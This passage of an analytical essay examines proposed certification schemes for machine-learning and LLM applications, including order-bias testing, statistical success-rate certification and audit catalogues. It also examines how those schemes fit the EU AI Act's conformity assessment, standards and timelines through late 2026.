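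The models in these experiments are now old. The four in the order bias test date from November 2024 to June 2025, according to Bena and colleagues, and the largest has 123 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes Kimi K3, an open model available by August 2026, as having 2.8 trillion. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, but newer models are still inconsistent between attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57% of single attempts but completed only 18% of the tasks all 20 times. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%.

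An authority could avoid the problem by certifying a success rate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws random prompts from a specified range, counts how often the system behaves well, and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. For the deployment files, a 95% confidence interval of this kind would run from about 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten attempts, and from about 69% to 100% for ten successes in ten. A buyer would learn much more from those ranges than from a pass, and would also see that ten attempts are too few.

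Bena and colleagues call their scheme the first to certify the non-functional properties of LLM-based applications. This is true only if certification must involve an authority, because Chaudhary and colleagues cite earlier work that statistically certified LLMs for fairness and safety.

### Secret training and manual work

If a developer keeps pre-training or adaptation secret, the authority can leave that dimension out of the certification model or judge it from the available documents. Under the first option, a developer who reveals nothing faces fewer checks than an open one, and both may receive a certificate for the same property. The second option relies on the developer's own account. Bena and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can still obstruct certification, and they plan a process for partial assessments. They also hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's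 internal workings, will eventually provide evidence that developers do not disclose.

Bena and colleagues had criticised existing methods for looking only at outputs, but they did not inspect any model's training in their own experiments, so they did not test whether evidence about training improves a certificate. The recommendation test covered examples in the prompt and the model's responses to them, and the other two tests covered only the finished text or file.

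Bena and colleagues also say the scheme's practical use is limited, mainly because the authority has to list every acceptable behaviour by hand. The deployment example already has 11 verification steps, and it is only an excerpt for one property. An incomplete list could also be unfair. If an LLM kept a service available by a third design the authority had not thought of, the application might be unable to get a certificate, however good the design was. They propose reusable templates and software that drafts the lists for people to review. They leave to future work the question of who is responsible for what over a certificate's lifetime.

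## How the proposals fit the EU AI Act's conformity assessment

Bena and colleagues left open who should be responsible for what during a certificate's lifetime. The EU AI Act settles much of this for high-risk systems. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to show that the system meets legal requirements. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and it involves an outside body only in some cases.

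A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

### What a high-risk system must show

Article 10 contains the Act's requirements on data, which Davenport (2025) quotes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and providers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting harmful bias. The Act thus addresses fairness mainly by regulating how providers handle data, and it sets no score that a finished model must reach.

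Transparency has a more practical meaning in the Act than in the group's 2020 taxonomy, where a person had to be able to step through the model's procedure. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires only that deployers, the organisations that use a system, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A large neural network might meet that standard if it came with good instructions.

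The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against the two threats in the group's malware example, which are poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. The article contains no numbers, so it has no equivalent of the group's 95% threshold for the detector. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

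The Act also covers more than the model. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2023), concluded from the draft Act that a system with a vulnerable model could still comply if other measures dealt with the risk, though this would not always be possible. Anisetti and colleagues (2023) similarly wrote that the behaviour of the whole application needs certifying. Yet their three factors cover only the data, the training and the model, so a weak malware detector would fail even if a second defence caught whatever it missed.

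### Who carries out the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* specifies who performs each conformity assessment. The table combines its rules with the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
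| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. For a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The notified body can renew the certificate after a reassessment, or suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements. A provider that assesses its own system does not get this certificate.

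The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Dates and standards in late 2026

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements. As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to meet the requirements.

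The standards matter because of a legal effect called presumption of conformity. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the provider must still comply, but no longer has to defend its own method in detail.

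The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The other standards were still in development that month.

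EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management system, which Article 17 of the Act requires. It can help a company show that it is properly organised, but it doesn't set out how to test whether a model is robust. As of October, there was no harmonised standard for robustness testing. If there were still none in December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body, unless the Commission had issued its own specifications by then.

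The delay leaves room for methods like the group's, but a certificate under one of its schemes would carry no presumption of conformity. A provider could include the evidence in its technical documentation, and a notified body could use the same tests in its assessment. Either way, the legal decision would depend on the Act's requirements, and the certificate would be only one piece of evidence.

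### Do policymakers prefer certification?

The 2023 article, which Damiani co-wrote, opens with the claim that policymakers, regulators and industry have "clearly identified" certification as their preferred form of assurance. It updates the group's old slogan to "why would you use an application driven by uncertified machine learning?" As evidence of a growing push for certification, it cites the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act and ALTAI, a 2020 checklist by an expert group that advised the Commission.

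ALTAI and the EU AI Act are weak evidence that policymakers generally prefer outside assessment. ALTAI's full title is *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*, so it is a tool for organisations to check their own systems. The Act, as adopted, relies on self-assessment in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. Policymakers did choose outside assessment for some biometric systems and some regulated products, so they consider it worthwhile in particular cases.

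Anisetti and colleagues also wrote that there was agreement in regulatory discussions that certification should cover everything involved in training and operating a model. The Act's requirements do cover this range, from the training data to the system in use, much as the three-factor scheme does, but the provider usually checks its own compliance.

### A bail-estimation tool

The group's 2020 experiment compared models that predict bail. Such a tool would probably be high-risk under the Act if a European court or police force used it, since law enforcement is one of the listed areas. The tool does not use biometrics, so the provider would assess it without a notified body, and the independent authority central to the group's proposals would have no required role.

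The group's fairness score could still help the provider look for bias. The provider can calculate it without knowing anyone's actual race, but needs that information to compare how real groups fare. The omnibus allows providers to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect bias, on conditions that include giving no other party access to it. Read literally, this could prevent a provider from sharing the data with an outside certifier, who would then have to rely on the provider's own calculations.

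Even with a good fairness score, the provider would have to declare the model's accuracy and justify that level as appropriate. The provider would also struggle to call the Connecticut training data representative of everyone for whom a court sets bail, because the records contain repeated rows and may have gaps.

A tool first sold in January 2028 would have to comply with the Act from the start. If a court had instead been using the tool since before 2 December 2027, the provider and the court would have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changed significantly before then.

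### A tumour-imaging system and the 2025 catalogue

For regulated products, the Act comes closer to what the group proposes. *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (2025), by Anisetti, Ardagna, Bena and Aneela Nasim, considers a system that outlines tumours in MRI scans. Its developers use federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Damiani was not a co-author.

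The paper treats healthcare as a high-risk domain, citing the 2021 draft of the Act. The amended Act uses a narrower test. Under its product rules, a medical AI product is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment because of risks to health or safety. Software that helps doctors find cancer would probably qualify. A notified body would then check the AI requirements as part of the medical device assessment and also assess the provider's quality management.

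The paper proposes a catalogue of 21 checks, or "controls", for five properties, and a four-step assessment procedure. The assessor first chooses the properties that matter for the system and decides what each means in that setting. The assessor then selects and configures the relevant controls, carries them out to collect evidence, and compares the evidence with each control's criteria. If the overall decision is positive, the procedure produces a report listing the properties, controls and evidence.

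The controls cover three phases of a system's life. Many serve several properties, so the numbers below add up to more than 21.

| Property | Controls on data collection | Controls on training | Controls on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Robustness | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Transparency | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The data controls fit Article 10 well. They include checks for sampling bias, wrong labels and duplicate records, and for whether the data represent diverse people and situations. The duplicate check would have caught the repeated rows in the Connecticut data. The evaluation controls cover whether the developers chose suitable performance measures and accounted for statistical uncertainty, which would help a provider justify the accuracy it declares.

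The catalogue has no fairness or privacy control in the evaluation phase. A system could therefore pass the fairness controls based on its data and training, without anyone testing whether the finished model discriminates. Under the catalogue's definition of privacy, nobody should be able to infer whether a person's record was in the training set, but neither of its two privacy controls requires anyone to attempt this. The 2020 proposal did the opposite and assessed only behaviour. The catalogue also has no control for deliberate attacks on the finished model, which Article 15 covers, or for monitoring a system after its release.

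The tumour example sets three criteria for reliability:

- **Data:** the scans must come from machines by at least three manufacturers and include three specified types of MRI image.
- **Training:** the developers must have chosen the model's settings by Bayesian search, a systematic method that uses earlier results to decide what to try next.
- **Evaluation:** the developers must have compared the model, using an adequate measure, with one of the same design trained on pooled data.

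None of these criteria sets a minimum level of performance. The last requires only that the comparison was made, so a system that missed most tumours could pass. A good system could fail the training criterion because its developers had used another sound method. Anisetti and colleagues call the scheme preliminary and leave trials on real systems to future work.

The missing thresholds are partly a problem with the law itself. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set meaningful thresholds, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and separate documents for each sector set the thresholds. The group's catalogue could then serve as a list of methods, but medical specialists and regulators would still have to decide what rate of missed tumours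 is acceptable.

### What an outside assessor should examine

The Milan group wants an authority to certify a particular system's properties. An Austrian proposal takes the same approach but puts more weight on statistics. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes an audit catalogue that the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA and scientific partners have developed since 2019. The catalogue requires a statistical definition of the cases the system is meant to handle, a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and a test on independently sampled data.

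For the tumour system, such a test might check the requirement that it find at least 95% of tumours in adults scanned at a certain group of hospitals. If the true rate were only 95%, the chance of finding every tumour in 59 randomly chosen cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A system that missed none of the 59 would therefore meet the requirement with 95% confidence. The result would not apply to children or other hospitals, but a buyer would know what the certificate covered.

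This is a clearer basis for a certificate than the tumour example in the 2025 catalogue, because a system with poor results would fail. It has also been used in practice, and Schweighofer and colleagues report that applying their catalogue revealed recurring problems, including test data that had leaked into training, poorly defined uses, neglected biases and a lack of checks for changing data. TÜV AUSTRIA has a commercial interest in certification, as do several of the Milan researchers through Moon Cloud.

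Another approach is to certify the company. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An audit against it can cover many systems and doesn't become obsolete whenever a model changes. It can also cover matters that testing a model wouldn't reveal, such as who is responsible for responding to complaints. But, as with SAP's "indirect certification", a well-organised company could still sell a bail tool that discriminates.

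ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, in the newsletter adamleonsmith, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, so it is not part of EU harmonisation. The harmonised standard for Article 17 is EN 18286. Quality management was the first of the Act's high-risk requirements to get a harmonised standard, probably in part because auditors already have long experience with it.

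Self-assessment also has practical advantages. The provider already has the training data and code that an outside authority may be unable to get, and it doesn't have to wait for one of a limited number of notified bodies. But the provider has a reason to choose easy tests and lenient thresholds. Market surveillance authorities can investigate and penalise providers, though this may happen only after a system has harmed someone.

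The case for an outside assessor is therefore strongest where mistakes are serious and hard for the people affected to notice. By that standard, the Act's treatment of bail tools is difficult to defend. A defendant cannot easily discover that a model would have recommended lower bail for someone of another race, and a provider may have little incentive to check. An independent test like the group's would be useful there even without the rest of its certification scheme.

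The approaches can also be combined. For high-risk medical devices, the Act already requires an outside assessment of both the product and the provider's quality management. Good management makes a system more likely to keep performing as it did when an assessor tested it.

### Certificates for systems that change

A certificate valid for four or five years may easily outlast the model it describes, since developers update models often. Bisconti and Galisai conclude that a single evaluation at launch is not enough, but note that repeating it in full after each update can be prohibitively expensive.

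The group proposes continuous certification. In their 2023 article, Anisetti and colleagues wrote that certification should follow a model through its life and also guide its development, so that each new version keeps the certified properties. They did not specify which changes should lead to which checks. Bisconti and Galisai are more specific and suggest monitoring some measures continuously, testing others at intervals, and requiring a formal reassessment when a change affects the system's purpose, risks or performance. The provider would write down in advance how to decide whether a change requires reassessment.

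The Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", whether or not the provider intends to distribute the modified system further. But if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

This exception could cover the group's method for replacing models during use. The provider of a bail tool could document the pool of models, the fairness score, and the rule for switching between them. It is debatable whether such a system "continues to learn", since each model is fixed and only the choice between them adapts. If the system does qualify, it could switch models without a new assessment. Adding a newly trained model to the pool would be harder to justify under the exception, unless the original plan had explained how the provider would train and test it.

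An application built on another company's LLM poses a further problem, because the supplier may change the model. The omnibus requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, and breaches can be fined. This agreement could give an assessor some of the evidence about training that the group's 2026 scheme may otherwise lack. But the omnibus does not require the supplier to publish its training data, and the two companies may disagree about how much information the provider needs.
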